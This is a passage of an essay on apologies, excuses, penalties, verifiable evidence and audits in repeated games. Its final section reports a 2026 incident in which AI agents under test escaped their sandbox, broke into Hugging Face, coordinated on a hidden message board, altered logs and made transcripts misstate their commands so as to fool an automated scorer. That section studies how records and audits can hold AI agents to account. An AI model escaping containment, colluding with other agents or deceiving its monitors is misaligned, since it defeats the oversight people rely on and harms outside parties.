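An independent experiment at Via, another ride-sharing company, provides better evidence that timing matters. A $5 coupon raised net spending if it followed a bad ride but had no significant effect at a random time. An apology without a coupon also had no significant effect. The benefit came from apologising for late pickups, not late arrivals.

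The effect of Uber's apologies also depended on how late the ride was. They worked best after slight and extreme delays, and worst after moderate ones. Halperin and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that traffic or weather can excuse an extreme delay. But their illustration of the theory doesn't support the prediction. In it, good and bad firms' delays follow bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for bad firms, so a longer delay always makes it more likely that the firm is bad. Extreme delays would be excusable only if very bad traffic or weather were more common than a bell curve implies.

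### After the third late ride

Some riders in the promise group had a second or third late ride during the experiment, and Halperin and colleagues randomly chose which of them would receive another apology. Further apologies without a coupon had no significant effect. A second apology with a coupon didn't help either. Riders who received a third apology with a coupon spent less and took fewer trips than riders who also had three late rides but received only two apologies.

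Halperin and colleagues think riders treated the apology as a promise that Uber then broke. As the previous section explained, a promise does more harm to someone who is likely to fail again. Arechar and colleagues' players also became much less cooperative when a partner claimed an accident twice in a row. Uber paid for each coupon that riders used, so even a costly signal can lose its value if the sender keeps repeating the mistake.

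In their VoxEU article, the researchers go further and write that by the end of the 84 days, customers who received a promise, even with a coupon, would have spent more without any apology. But for the promise with a coupon, they estimate a 0.6% drop in spending with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the data don't show whether it did harm. The evidence against the promise without a coupon is stronger but still borderline.

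### Apologies that a court can't hear

Legislatures can change the legal risk of apologizing for everyone at once. American states lowered it for doctors by keeping their apologies out of malpractice trials. These apology laws should reduce lawsuits if the risk mainly kept honest doctors from apologizing, but could increase them if the risk was what made apologies believable.

Ho and Liu's malpractice study supports apology laws. Varela points out that its public data include only cases in which the patient received a payment (*Why do apology laws fail*). McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) used more complete records from 2004 to 2014, which included claims that never became lawsuits (*"Sorry" Is Never Enough*). The records came from an insurer that covered 90% of American doctors in one specialty.

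They found that the laws made lawsuits more likely and raised the average payment for doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference for those who did. McMichael (2020), in *Insuring Apologies*, also found that the laws raised annual malpractice premiums by about $5,000 for surgeons, $1,700 for internists and $7,200 for obstetricians. Overall, the evidence now suggests that the laws don't reduce litigation, although Ho and Liu's result may still hold for the paid claims they studied.

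Varela's explanation is that people make more insincere apologies when they have less to lose by apologizing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor used to lose 5 on average by apologizing because a patient might use the apology in court, and that a new law reduces this loss to 3.

| | What forgiveness is worth to a sincere doctor | What it is worth to an insincere doctor | Who apologises before the law | Who apologises after it |
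|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long relationship | 10 | 4 | Only the sincere doctor | Both |
| Short relationship | 4 | 2 | Neither | Only the sincere doctor |

In long relationships, only sincere doctors apologized before the law. Under the law, insincere doctors apologize too, so patients who would have accepted a sincere apology now reject all apologies. In short relationships, the penalty for apologizing used to be so high that even sincere doctors kept quiet, and the law makes honest apologies possible. Varela argues that this fits the results for surgeons, who usually see a patient for a single operation, and for other doctors, who may treat the same patient for years. The theory explains the harm among the other doctors better than the lack of any benefit among surgeons.

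In Varela's model, the law gives insincere doctors a second reason to apologise. Before the law took effect, a judge could identify some guilty doctors by the apologies their patients had rejected. Afterwards, those doctors look the same in court as doctors who never apologised, including innocent ones. The judge therefore awards higher damages on average against this group, which gives insincere doctors more reason to settle before trial.

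Another possible explanation, unrelated to sincerity, is that an apology can alert patients to a mistake. A patient injured in an operation can usually tell where the injury came from, but someone whose doctor missed a diagnosis may not suspect a mistake until the doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can then look for other evidence. McMichael and colleagues consider their results consistent with such a gap between what doctors and patients know.

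If apologies alert patients to mistakes, more patients should make claims, whereas if patients no longer believe apologies, fewer should drop claims they have already made. Seidmann and Frones (2025), in *Why Have Apology Laws Failed?*, think the evidence mainly shows the second pattern. In their model, apology laws make apologies carry so little risk that no doctor can use one to show sincerity, and no patient drops a claim before trial.

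Varela notes that apology laws in most American states protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I am sorry this happened to you", while six states also protect admissions of fault. So in most states with such a law, a doctor can express sympathy without legal risk but takes a risk by saying what went wrong.

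## Explanations and excuses: intention, skill and care

After a medical error, an explanation can tell a patient whether anyone was careless and whether it could happen again, which a doctor's sympathy doesn't. But explanations can be false, and people who expect others to accept their excuses may take less care to avoid mistakes.

### What to say about a late delivery

Suppose Ann runs a small delivery firm and Ben's parcel arrives a day late. An explanation is any account of why this happened. *Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) divides accounts of unwelcome behaviour into excuses and justifications. Under the distinction in *A Plea for Excuses* (Austin, 1956), Ann offers an excuse if she admits that the delay was bad but doesn't accept full responsibility, and a justification if she accepts responsibility but argues that the delay was acceptable, or even right.

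She could also deny the accusation or confess that the delay was both bad and her fault. *Accounting for organizational misconduct* (1992) sorts accounts similarly, by whether the speaker admits harm and whether they admit responsibility.

| Reply | What Ann admits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | The delay was bad, but not fully her fault | "The van broke down." |
| Justification | She caused the delay, but for a good reason | "The roads were icy, so I kept my driver at home." |
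| Denial | Nothing | "It was on your doorstep yesterday." |
| Confession | The delay was bad and it was her fault | "I did a better-paid job first." |

A confession needn't explain anything. If Ann says only "It was my fault", Ben can't tell whether she forgot the parcel or put another customer first.

Austin points out that few excuses clear the speaker completely. Someone who breaks a dish may have no better defence than clumsiness, which is itself a fault. Austin also describes a man who sets out to shoot his own donkey and kills his neighbour's. He leaves the reader to work out that the man did it by mistake if he confused the two animals, and by accident if they moved as he fired. The man meant his neighbour no harm in either case, but the mistake suggests that he should look more carefully, and the accident that he should wait until the animals stand apart.

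Baron's *Excuses, Excuses* emphasises that excusing is also different from forgiving. If the van really broke down, Ann may have done nothing that needs forgiveness, whereas if she did the better-paid job first, Ben can forgive her even though she has no excuse. Even if he accepts her excuse completely, he still has to decide whether to trust her with the next parcel.

### Was it intended, and will it happen again?

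In the original game, everyone slips in 5% of rounds. Suppose instead that one in ten well-meaning partners is unskilled and slips in 30% of rounds, while the rest still slip in 5%. Ann defects, and Ben knows that she did it by accident. Out of 1,000 well-meaning partners, 45 of the 900 skilled ones and 30 of the 100 unskilled ones would slip in a given round, so the chance that Ann is unskilled has risen from 10% to 40%. A second accident in a row would raise it to 80%.

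So an excuse can be bad news for Ben even when he believes it. He can expect 1.9 points a round from a skilled partner but only 1.15 from an unskilled one. The game lasts nine more rounds on average, so the difference is worth about 6.8 points to him. If Ann is unskilled and switching to a skilled partner would lose him fewer points than that, he should switch, even though she has done nothing wrong.

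"It was an accident" tells Ben about Ann's intention but not about her future error rate. For that he needs to know the cause.

| Why the parcel was late | Did Ann intend it? | Will it happen again? | What Ben should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van broke down, and she has repaired it | No | Probably not | Carry on |
| She is bad at planning routes | No | Yes | Help her, give her easier jobs or find someone else |
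| Ben hadn't paid for the last parcel | Yes | Not if he pays on time | Pay her |
| She always puts better-paid jobs first | Yes | Yes | Penalise her or leave |

Unintentional defections are sometimes more likely to recur than intentional ones. If Ann is retaliating over a bill Ben hasn't paid, she may stop as soon as he pays it, but if she defects because she plans poorly, she will keep doing so however well he treats her.

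### Failures of skill and failures of honesty

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) argue in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that people judge poor work and dishonesty differently. Competent people sometimes do poor work, so one failure is weak evidence of incompetence. But people tend to assume that honest people never cheat, so a single deliberate fraud seems to prove that someone is dishonest. Admitting guilt should therefore do less harm after a failure of competence than after a failure of integrity.

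In one experiment, 200 students imagined that they were hiring a tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter said that the candidate had reportedly filed a tax return understating a client's gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either took responsibility, apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

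In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board, which found her guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

| Accusation and ruling | Her integrity, after apology | Her integrity, after denial | Likelihood of hiring, after apology | Likelihood of hiring, after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, no ruling | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
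| Fraud, no ruling | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Ignorance, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Fraud, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Ignorance, innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Fraud, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Without a ruling, denying fraud clearly worked better than apologizing for it. The evidence that apologizing works better for ignorance is weaker. An apology made the candidate seem more honest, but it raised the likelihood of hiring her by only 0.34 points, which could easily be chance. Students also rated her about equally competent after an apology (4.56) and a denial (4.46).

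The apology included a promise and the denial included a rival explanation, so the experiment didn't compare a bare admission with a bare denial. Fuoli and colleagues cite two later studies in which denial again did better after failures of integrity, but members of the original team led both. One of them, *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), also tested a refusal to comment. Silence was a poor response to both kinds of failure, because it neither denies guilt nor signals that the person will do better.

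The length of the relationship may matter too. Kim and colleagues cite a repeated-game study by William Bottom and his colleagues, in which admitting a betrayal could restore cooperation better than denying it after a short interaction, but denying it could work better after a long one.

### What a guilty person gains by denying it

A candidate who really didn't know the rules has good reason to admit it, because apologising leaves her slightly better off if nobody investigates and much better off if the board later finds her guilty.

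The choice is harder for a cheat. On the hiring ratings, denying the fraud gains her 0.88 points if nobody investigates and loses her 1.25 if the board finds her guilty. Denial therefore pays unless the chance of exposure is above about 41%. (This is only a rough guide, since the two figures come from different experiments.)

Students gave cheats similar integrity ratings whether they had lied by denying it (2.72) or apologised (2.63), but the liar did much worse in hiring. Students who thought both candidates equally dishonest still preferred to hire the one who had admitted cheating. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that students barely penalised cheats for having lied therefore holds for the integrity ratings but not for hiring.

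A cheat might do even better by claiming ignorance. The tax return was the same in every version of the interview, but the candidate received a hiring rating a full point higher after apologizing for ignorance than after apologizing for fraud. The recruiter stated the cause in the experiment, but elsewhere the accused can often suggest it herself, and a liar is then as tempted to say "I didn't know" as "it was an accident".

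Lying about an error is risky if someone can check, because a person who only lacked skill can then seem dishonest. When the candidate denied an error caused by ignorance and the board found her guilty, students rated her integrity at 2.62, almost the same rating they gave a candidate who had admitted fraud.

### How trust recovers after a lie

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) followed the effects of deception over seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, each of the 262 participants received $6, which they could keep or pass to a partner. Money they passed tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

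The partner was fictitious and followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants who kept their money still learned what the partner would have returned, so everyone saw the same behaviour. They differed only in the messages they received:

1. Before each of the first two rounds, half of them received a false promise that the partner would return $12.
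2. Before round 3, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 every time from then on, both, or neither.

The next table shows, in percentage points, how much each message changed the share of participants who passed their money, compared with participants who received no messages. The figures are estimates from Schweitzer and colleagues' statistical model.

| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
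|---|---|---|---|---|
| False promises before rounds 1 and 2 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
| Promise before round 3 | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Apology before round 3 | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |

The promise sped up recovery, but by round 6 the partner's fair behaviour alone had produced nearly as much. A promise raised passing in round 3 by about 58 points when the partner had not lied earlier, but by only about 7 points when they had.

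The apology made no clear difference. The partner admitted in the apology to having "tried taking so much", which confirmed that the betrayal was deliberate, and said nothing about future rounds. In the promise, the partner did say what would happen next, which participants needed to know before passing their money. Schweitzer and colleagues also mention the lack of an explanation as a possible reason the apology failed.

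They conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception. "Never" goes beyond the evidence, because participants made only four decisions after first seeing a fair return, one of them in a round they knew was the last. The estimated permanent loss of 37 points comes from extending a fitted curve and has a standard error of 17 points.

The lies were profitable at first. Without any later message, a lying partner would have earned $4.62 more per round than a silent one in the first two rounds and $1.89 less per round in the next four, leaving the liar about $1.70 ahead after six rounds. If the long-run estimate is right, the liar then loses a further $3.33 every round and falls behind in round 7.

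The experiment involved broken promises rather than false excuses, so it doesn't show how much harm a false excuse does. But someone whose excuse turns out to be false has a similar problem, because their next explanation will probably be less convincing even if it is true.

### When excuses make people careless

Honest excuses can cause trouble too. Suppose Ben can always tell that Ann's defections are accidents, but can't see how careful she is. Ann can give up k points a round to take care, which lowers her error rate from 15% to 5%.

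An accident saves Ann 1 point and loses Ben 3, so the pair loses 2. Care prevents one accident every ten rounds, which saves the pair 0.2 points a round. The pair is therefore better off with Ann taking care if k is below 0.2. But if Ben forgives every accident, Ann loses by taking care, because she gives up k points a round and also saves a point less often. She therefore doesn't take care, and her error rate stays at 15%.

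If everyone is careless, accidents make up a larger share of defections, so people have better reason to believe excuses. But there are also more accidents to excuse.

Suppose Ben charges Ann a penalty of f points for each accident instead. She will take care if

(0.15 − 0.05) × (f − 1) > k, or f > 1 + 10k.

When k is 0.05, any penalty above 1.5 points is enough to make care worthwhile. The table shows the pair's loss per round, at the smallest such penalty, from Ann's accidents, the points she gives up to take care and any points she destroys.

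| Cost of care (k) | Penalty needed | Loss if Ben forgives everything | Loss if Ann pays Ben the penalty | Loss if she destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.12 | 2.2 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.525 |

If Ann gives Ben the penalty points, a penalty is better than full forgiveness whenever k is below 0.2. The penalty needed then only partly compensates Ben for the 3 points he lost. If she destroys the points instead, careful players still waste some on penalties for unavoidable accidents, and a penalty is better only when k is below 0.1. When care is very burdensome, Ben should forgive her without a penalty.

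He could also make her careful by ending the relationship after any accident, but they would then lose up to 18 points each. A quota on excuses would be a milder way to do this.

A good explanation can reduce the points lost to penalties. Suppose storms cause the accidents that happen even when Ann is careful, and missed alarms cause the rest. If Ben can tell which caused an accident, he can forgive those caused by storms and penalise only those caused by missed alarms. Ann still has a reason to take care, and if she does, she is never penalised, so the pair loses no points to penalties even when a penalty would destroy points. If Ben can't tell, Ann will blame every accident on a storm.

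### A discount for owning up

One objection is that people who expect a penalty will hide their mistakes. Ann can't do this in the original game, because Ben sees every defection. But suppose some accidents are hard to notice, such as a parcel that gets wet and dries out again, and Ben discovers only half of them.

With k at 0.05, a penalty of 1.6 points would make Ann careful if Ben saw everything. Because he doesn't, she can keep quiet and lose only 0.8 points per accident on average. That is less than the 1 point per accident she saves by being careless, so she neither confesses nor takes care.

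Ben could promise to forgive everything she reports. She would then have no reason to hide her accidents, but also no reason to prevent them, and she could defect on purpose and report it as an accident.

A reduced penalty for early disclosure avoids both problems. Suppose Ann loses 1.6 points for an accident she reports before Ben finds it and 3.4 for one he discovers himself. She would lose 1.7 points on average by keeping quiet, so she does better to report it. Either way, her average loss per accident is above the 1.5 points needed to make her take care and the 1 point needed to deter deliberate defection. Ben has to create much of the discount by raising the penalty for concealment, because the penalty for a reported accident must stay high enough to keep Ann careful.

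Early disclosure can also reduce the damage. If Ann calls the day before to say the parcel will be late, Ben may be able to make other arrangements. If that saves him 1 of the 3 points he would have lost, it halves the pair's loss from the accident.

Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that managers should place more trust in people who have been honest or less in those who have lied.

The discount is unfair to people who don't notice their own mistakes. If Ann doesn't know the parcel got wet, she can't report it. If Ben then finds out, he will charge her 3.4 points, just as if she had hidden it.

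It also depends on Ben having a reasonable chance of discovering accidents. If he discovered only one in ten, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 15 points, close to the 18 points that Ann gains from the whole relationship. If he discovered fewer than about 8%, she would rather leave than accept a penalty large enough to make her report accidents and take care. Ben would then need a way to discover more of them.

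## Verifiable evidence: records and audits

Ann could hide some accidents because Ben rarely found out about them. He would find out more often if he could look at a record. Suppose her van carries a tracker that logs every stop and fault. She can refuse to show Ben the log, but she can't convincingly forge it, which makes it *verifiable evidence*. Ben then no longer has to take her claim of an accident on trust, and he may learn a lot without asking for the log.

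### Why silence becomes incriminating

In the original game, 45 of the 140 defections Ben sees are accidents. If every accident leaves a log that proves it, and showing the log is free, all 45 accidental defectors will show theirs. Ben then knows that the other 95 defected deliberately, although none of them has admitted it.

When logs record degrees of fault, Ben reaches the same result in several steps. Suppose the log records what share of a delay was due to a fault in the van, and any share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Ann wants Ben to believe the share was as high as possible.

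1. If nobody showed a log, Ben would assume the average, 50%.
2. Anyone whose log shows more than 50% would therefore do better to show it.
3. The average among the rest is now 25%, so anyone above 25% shows theirs too.
4. The average keeps halving, until only people whose logs show 0% have nothing to gain by speaking up.

Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a box that can hold 100 apples. If a seller who can't lie says the box contains at least six, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty.

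Milgrom (1981) proves the result more directly in *Good News and Bad News*. Ann can always show her log, so she never has to accept less credit than it would earn her. Ben makes no systematic mistakes, so the credit he gives must be right on average. If nobody gets less credit than they deserve and the average is right, nobody can get more than they deserve.

With cheap talk, Ben could always ignore everything Ann said. Milgrom rules this out for evidence, because a buyer who ignored proof would be acting against his own interests. The argument doesn't depend on a long relationship. Grossman chose a seller who will never meet the buyer again, since that seller has the most to gain by misleading him.

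### When silence has an innocent explanation

Milgrom points out that the buyer must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If trackers sometimes fail, Ben can't tell whether Ann is hiding a log or doesn't have one.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives two theories of why managers withhold news about their firms. In the better-known one, investors don't know whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Disclosure can also harm the person who makes it. For example, Ann's log might show her rivals where her customers live.

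The table shows what happens to the unravelling in each case. Tracker failures are independent of who caused the delay. The burden of showing a log is measured in percentage points of credit.

| How often a log exists | Cost of showing it | Logs that Ann shows | Ben's estimate if she is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | None | All | 0% |
| 9 times in 10 | None | Above 24% | 24% |
| Half the time | None | Above 41% | 41% |
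| Always | 20 points | Above 40% | 20% |
| Always | 50 points or more | None | 50% |

If trackers work half the time, someone whose log shows 0% can get credit for 41% by keeping quiet. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive likewise announces good results and stays silent about bad ones. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models both obstacles for a manager facing investors who have their own information, and finds that the manager discloses only sufficiently good news.

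Honest people without a log are at a disadvantage. On average, the van caused 50% of their delays, but Ben attributes only 41% to it, or 24% if trackers are more reliable. More reliable trackers therefore increase the disadvantage for the few people whose trackers fail.

A log can also be too long to read in full. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only some of a salesman's data, the salesman will present the most favourable items. If Ben has time to read only three of fifty entries and Ann chooses them, he should assume that the other 47 are no better than the worst of those three.

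### An alternative for people without proof

Suppose 20% of accidents in the original game leave no log, and Ben cuts off anyone who can't show a log after an accident. Forgiveness is worth 18 points to Ann, so she loses 0.05 × 0.2 × 18 = 0.18 points a round on average. That is more than three times the 0.055 points a round she would waste by destroying 1.1 points after every slip.

Ben could let her choose between showing a log and destroying 1.1 points. The loss still deters deliberate defection, but she incurs it only when she has no log, so the waste falls to 0.011 points a round. This also gives her a reason to keep her tracker working.

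Grossman proposes a similar solution for sellers who can't afford to prove their products' quality. They can offer a warranty that fully compensates the buyer if the product fails, so he doesn't need to care how good it is. He should be suspicious of a seller who offers anything less. Grossman assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of a breakdown, but Ben might stop helping Ann avoid slips if she fully compensated him for them.

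### Checking only those who ask for leniency

Ben may also have to pay to examine a log, perhaps because he needs a mechanic to interpret it. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied a contract between two people. The first has an uncertain income, which the other can learn only through a costly check. They agree in advance how much the first person will pay the other and when a check will take place.

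If checks cannot be random, the best contract has the payer hand over a fixed amount without a check when his income is high. When it is low, he asks for a check and pays less. The unchecked payment has to be fixed, because otherwise he would always report whichever income let him pay least. Townsend compares this to a business loan, where the firm either repays an agreed sum or declares bankruptcy and opens its books.

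Ann and Ben could use the same rule. Ann would automatically give up 1.1 points whenever she defected, unless she claimed it was an accident and agreed to a check.

Townsend then shows that checking every such claim is wasteful. If a check is certain, a liar is worse off than someone who tells the truth, so the chance of a check can fall somewhat before lying becomes worthwhile. Harsher penalties allow rarer checks, and if there were no limit to how much a liar could suffer, checks could be almost arbitrarily rare.

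### One claim in 18

A false claim of accident gains Ann 1 point and exposure loses her 18, so, as with false apologies, Ben can deter her by checking more than one claim in 18. He can't make checks much rarer by threatening a bigger penalty, because she could simply leave. (Noise lowers the value of the relationship to about 17 points, but it also makes trying to defect slightly less profitable, so the rate hardly changes.)

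If nobody lies, each player claims an accident in 5% of rounds. When a check costs v points, the expected cost is 0.05 × v/18, or about 0.0028v a round per player. If v is under about 20 points, the amount Ann earns in ten rounds of cooperation, this is less than the 0.055 points wasted by a destroyed apology payment.

Random retaliation is harder for audits to beat. It wastes about 0.033 points a round, so audits waste less only if v is below 12. If Ann pays Ben instead of destroying her points, nothing is wasted, and no audit can improve on that. Audits are more useful where payments work badly, for example because the victim could invent complaints or the offender is too rich to care.

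Checking one claim in 18 deters people who weigh up the consequences, but a partner who tries to defect every round regardless and always claims an accident has only a 36% chance of being caught before the game ends. Ben could also check any claim made one round after another claim. Most habitual defectors would then face a check by the second round, while an honest player slips twice in a row in only one pair of rounds in 400. This would nearly double the cost of auditing, to about 0.005v a round.

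### When the audit is wrong

If a check misses a lie with probability m, Ben must check a fraction 1/(18(1 − m)) of Ann's claims to deter her from lying. When m is 0.5, he must check one claim in nine.

Ben may also check a real accident and wrongly conclude that it was deliberate, with probability f. At the original rate, Ann loses an average of 0.05 × (1/18) × f × 18 = 0.05f points a round this way. A milder penalty wouldn't reduce her average loss, because Ben would have to check proportionally more often. If the penalty is ending the relationship, Ben loses as much as Ann does, so their combined loss from her slips is 0.1f points a round.

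The table shows the highest cost per check at which audits still waste less than destroyed payments, counting both players' losses.

| | No accidents condemned | 10% condemned | 30% condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lies missed | 20 | 16 | 9 |
| 20% of lies missed | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| 50% of lies missed | 10 | 6 | None |

In the worst case, even free audits waste more than the payments would. Missing logs also count as errors if Ben treats them as proof of guilt. If 20% of accidents leave no log, f is at least 0.2.

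### Getting Ben to check

If the threat of an audit works, nobody lies, so Ben never finds a lie and can save v points by not checking. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004) makes the general point that nobody will give up payoff to observe a partner whose action they can already predict. But if Ann realises that Ben has stopped checking, she can lie safely.

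*Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 2002) solves this problem by having players test each other. It divides the game into segments of K rounds. With two players, a segment works as follows.

1. Each player secretly picks one round in which to pay to observe the other, and two rounds in which to depart from the agreed action.
2. At the end, both announce at the same time which rounds they picked and what they saw.
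3. If the announcements conflict, both stop cooperating for good. If they agree, a new segment begins, with payoffs adjusted so that neither player gains by choosing particular rounds.

If Ben doesn't look and guesses that Ann kept to the agreement, he has a 2/K chance of being wrong. This chance is small in a long segment, but a patient player has too much to lose to risk it. Each player pays for only one observation per segment, so the average cost per round becomes tiny as K grows.

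Ben-Porath and Kahneman give the example of two business partners who would earn 1 each per round if both worked. If they could see only their joint output, which also depends on luck, they could earn no more than 1 between them. If they can pay to observe each other, they can earn almost 2, however expensive each observation is, provided they are patient enough.

Ann could test Ben in the same way by occasionally defecting on purpose and filing a false claim that a proper check would expose. Skipping a check would save him v points but lose him 18 if the claim was a test. Tests must therefore make up more than v/18 of all claims, and each test loses the pair 2 points. With these losses included, audits waste less than destroyed payments only if v is below about 5, rather than below 20. If v is above 18, no number of tests will persuade Ben to check.

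With logs, Ann could use a test that takes less effort, putting a random number in each one and asking Ben to quote it. He would have to open the log to find the number, though he might still not read the rest carefully.

Ben could also hire an auditor, but the auditor would be tempted to skip checks too. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that can give a monitor a reason to do the work even when observing takes effort and nobody else sees the results. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that random audits, in which everyone has the same chance of being checked in every round, can sustain cooperation in large groups if players are patient enough given the group's size and the information available.

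Ann also has to believe that Ben checks. If she thinks there is only an even chance that he checks at all, he has to check one claim in nine to deter her. Rare checks give her little evidence either way. Even if Ben checks one claim in 18, someone who lies ten times has a 56% chance of never being caught. Marinovic and Szydlowski argue that people who repeatedly get away with manipulation come to think their monitors are ineffective, and may manipulate partly to test them.

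Some people won't lie even if nobody checks. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how often an employer monitored its staff. A significant share of employees cheated when they stood to gain, but a substantial share didn't respond to changes in monitoring. Employees' responses were related to how well they thought their employer treated them.

### Proof of what Ann meant to do

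Ben already knows that Ann defected, so he learns nothing new from a log showing that the van never reached his house. He needs evidence of what she intended. Even a genuine breakdown doesn't prove she meant to come, because she might have planned to do a better-paid job that day anyway.

Suppose every accidental defector can prove a breakdown, but so can 10% of deliberate defectors, by coincidence. Ben's 140 defections then include 45 accidents and 9.5 deliberate defections with proof, so a defection with proof has an 83% chance of being accidental. Deliberate defectors may also arrange their own proof, for example by booking the van in for repairs on the day of Ben's delivery. If half of them can produce proof, the chance falls to 49%.

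A record made before an error is more convincing than one made afterwards. If a loading list shows that Ben's parcel was on the van when the van broke down, Ann probably meant to deliver it. People seldom write down their intentions before they act. AI agents often do, but such a record helps only if it matches what actually produced the action.

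## What an AI agent's records and self-reports can prove

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through a task on its own in many steps. The software around it can log every step, and many models also write out their reasoning before they act. People seldom keep such records, so AI agents might recover from accidental defections more easily than people do.

1. The agent's system records what the agent does.
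2. The partner can tell that the records are authentic.
3. The records reveal what the agent intended.
4. Checking them costs less than other signals, such as a costly apology.
5. The partner responds correctly to what the records show.

If all five are true, Ben can forgive accidents and punish betrayals without anyone destroying points or retaliating by mistake. The fifth depends on how partners behave, which the next section covers. The first four concern the evidence itself, and two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how well they hold outside a game.

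### Records with gaps

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then went to OpenAI to find out why.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had left for each other on an improvised message board. This is a much fuller record than investigators of a human burglary would have.

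Even so, the records had gaps. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's actions, and none gave times for individual actions. Some agents also exchanged files outside the board.

A record is also of no use until somebody reads it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several missed chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to another board, and they advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

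### A log that Ann can't quietly rewrite

Suppose Ann's delivery firm now uses an AI agent, and the agent leaves Ben's parcel at the depot. The van later breaks down, and Ann wants Ben to believe the breakdown caused the delay. She could edit the log without being detected, unless it is tamper-evident.

A hash chain is one way to do this. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and the previous fingerprint. In this toy version, each entry's text yields a two-digit number. The agent multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new number and keeps the last two digits as the new fingerprint.

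| Entry | Its number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after Ann rewrites the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, left Ben's parcel at the depot | 41 | 41 | 64 |
| 09:20, van broke down | 58 | 7 × 41 + 58 = 345, so 45 | 06 |
| 10:00, cancelled Ben's delivery | 23 | 7 × 45 + 23 = 338, so 38 | 65 |

The agent sends Ben the number 38 at 10:00. If Ann then changes the first entry to "loaded Ben's parcel", whose number is 64, the chain ends in 65 instead of 38, so Ben can see that something has changed.

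Ann could get around this toy version by also changing the second entry so that its number became 97, which would bring the last fingerprint back to 38. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have about 10^77 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a chosen fingerprint.

With a real hash function, Ben knows that the entries existed in this form and order when he received the fingerprint, but not that they are true or complete. The agent could have written "loaded Ben's parcel" in the first place. If Ben receives nothing until 10:00, Ann has an hour to rewrite the first entry, so the agent should send a fingerprint after each entry.

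In the Hugging Face case, the agents found ways to make a transcript list one command while the computer ran another. They did this to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. A hash chain would have preserved these false entries. METR found them in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases it noticed were small tests and easy to spot, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

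The agents also edited log files they could access, but this didn't affect METR's transcripts, which a separate system had recorded. The message board was less secure because agents had administrator access to its server by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied its contents. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed old messages but can't rule it out. Hourly fingerprints of the board's contents, stored somewhere else, would probably have shown whether they did.

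### Which program was running

Ben may also want to know which program wrote the log. Hardware attestation can tell him.

1. As Ann's server starts, a chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. Ben sends the chip a random number that he has never used before.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key.
4. Ben checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint belongs to the program he expected.

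A valid signature shows that the chip attested to that program after Ben sent his number. If the program also signs its log entries, he knows they came from that program.

One weakness is that Ann owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. An attacker could use it to extract Intel's attestation keys and produce signatures that look just like genuine ones.

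Ben also can't use attestation to predict what the program will do, because that depends on what the program reads while it runs. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran the same internal research model. Their original instructions allowed only one specified method for solving each task, but they may have treated other agents' messages as new instructions. More than 90% of the agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack.

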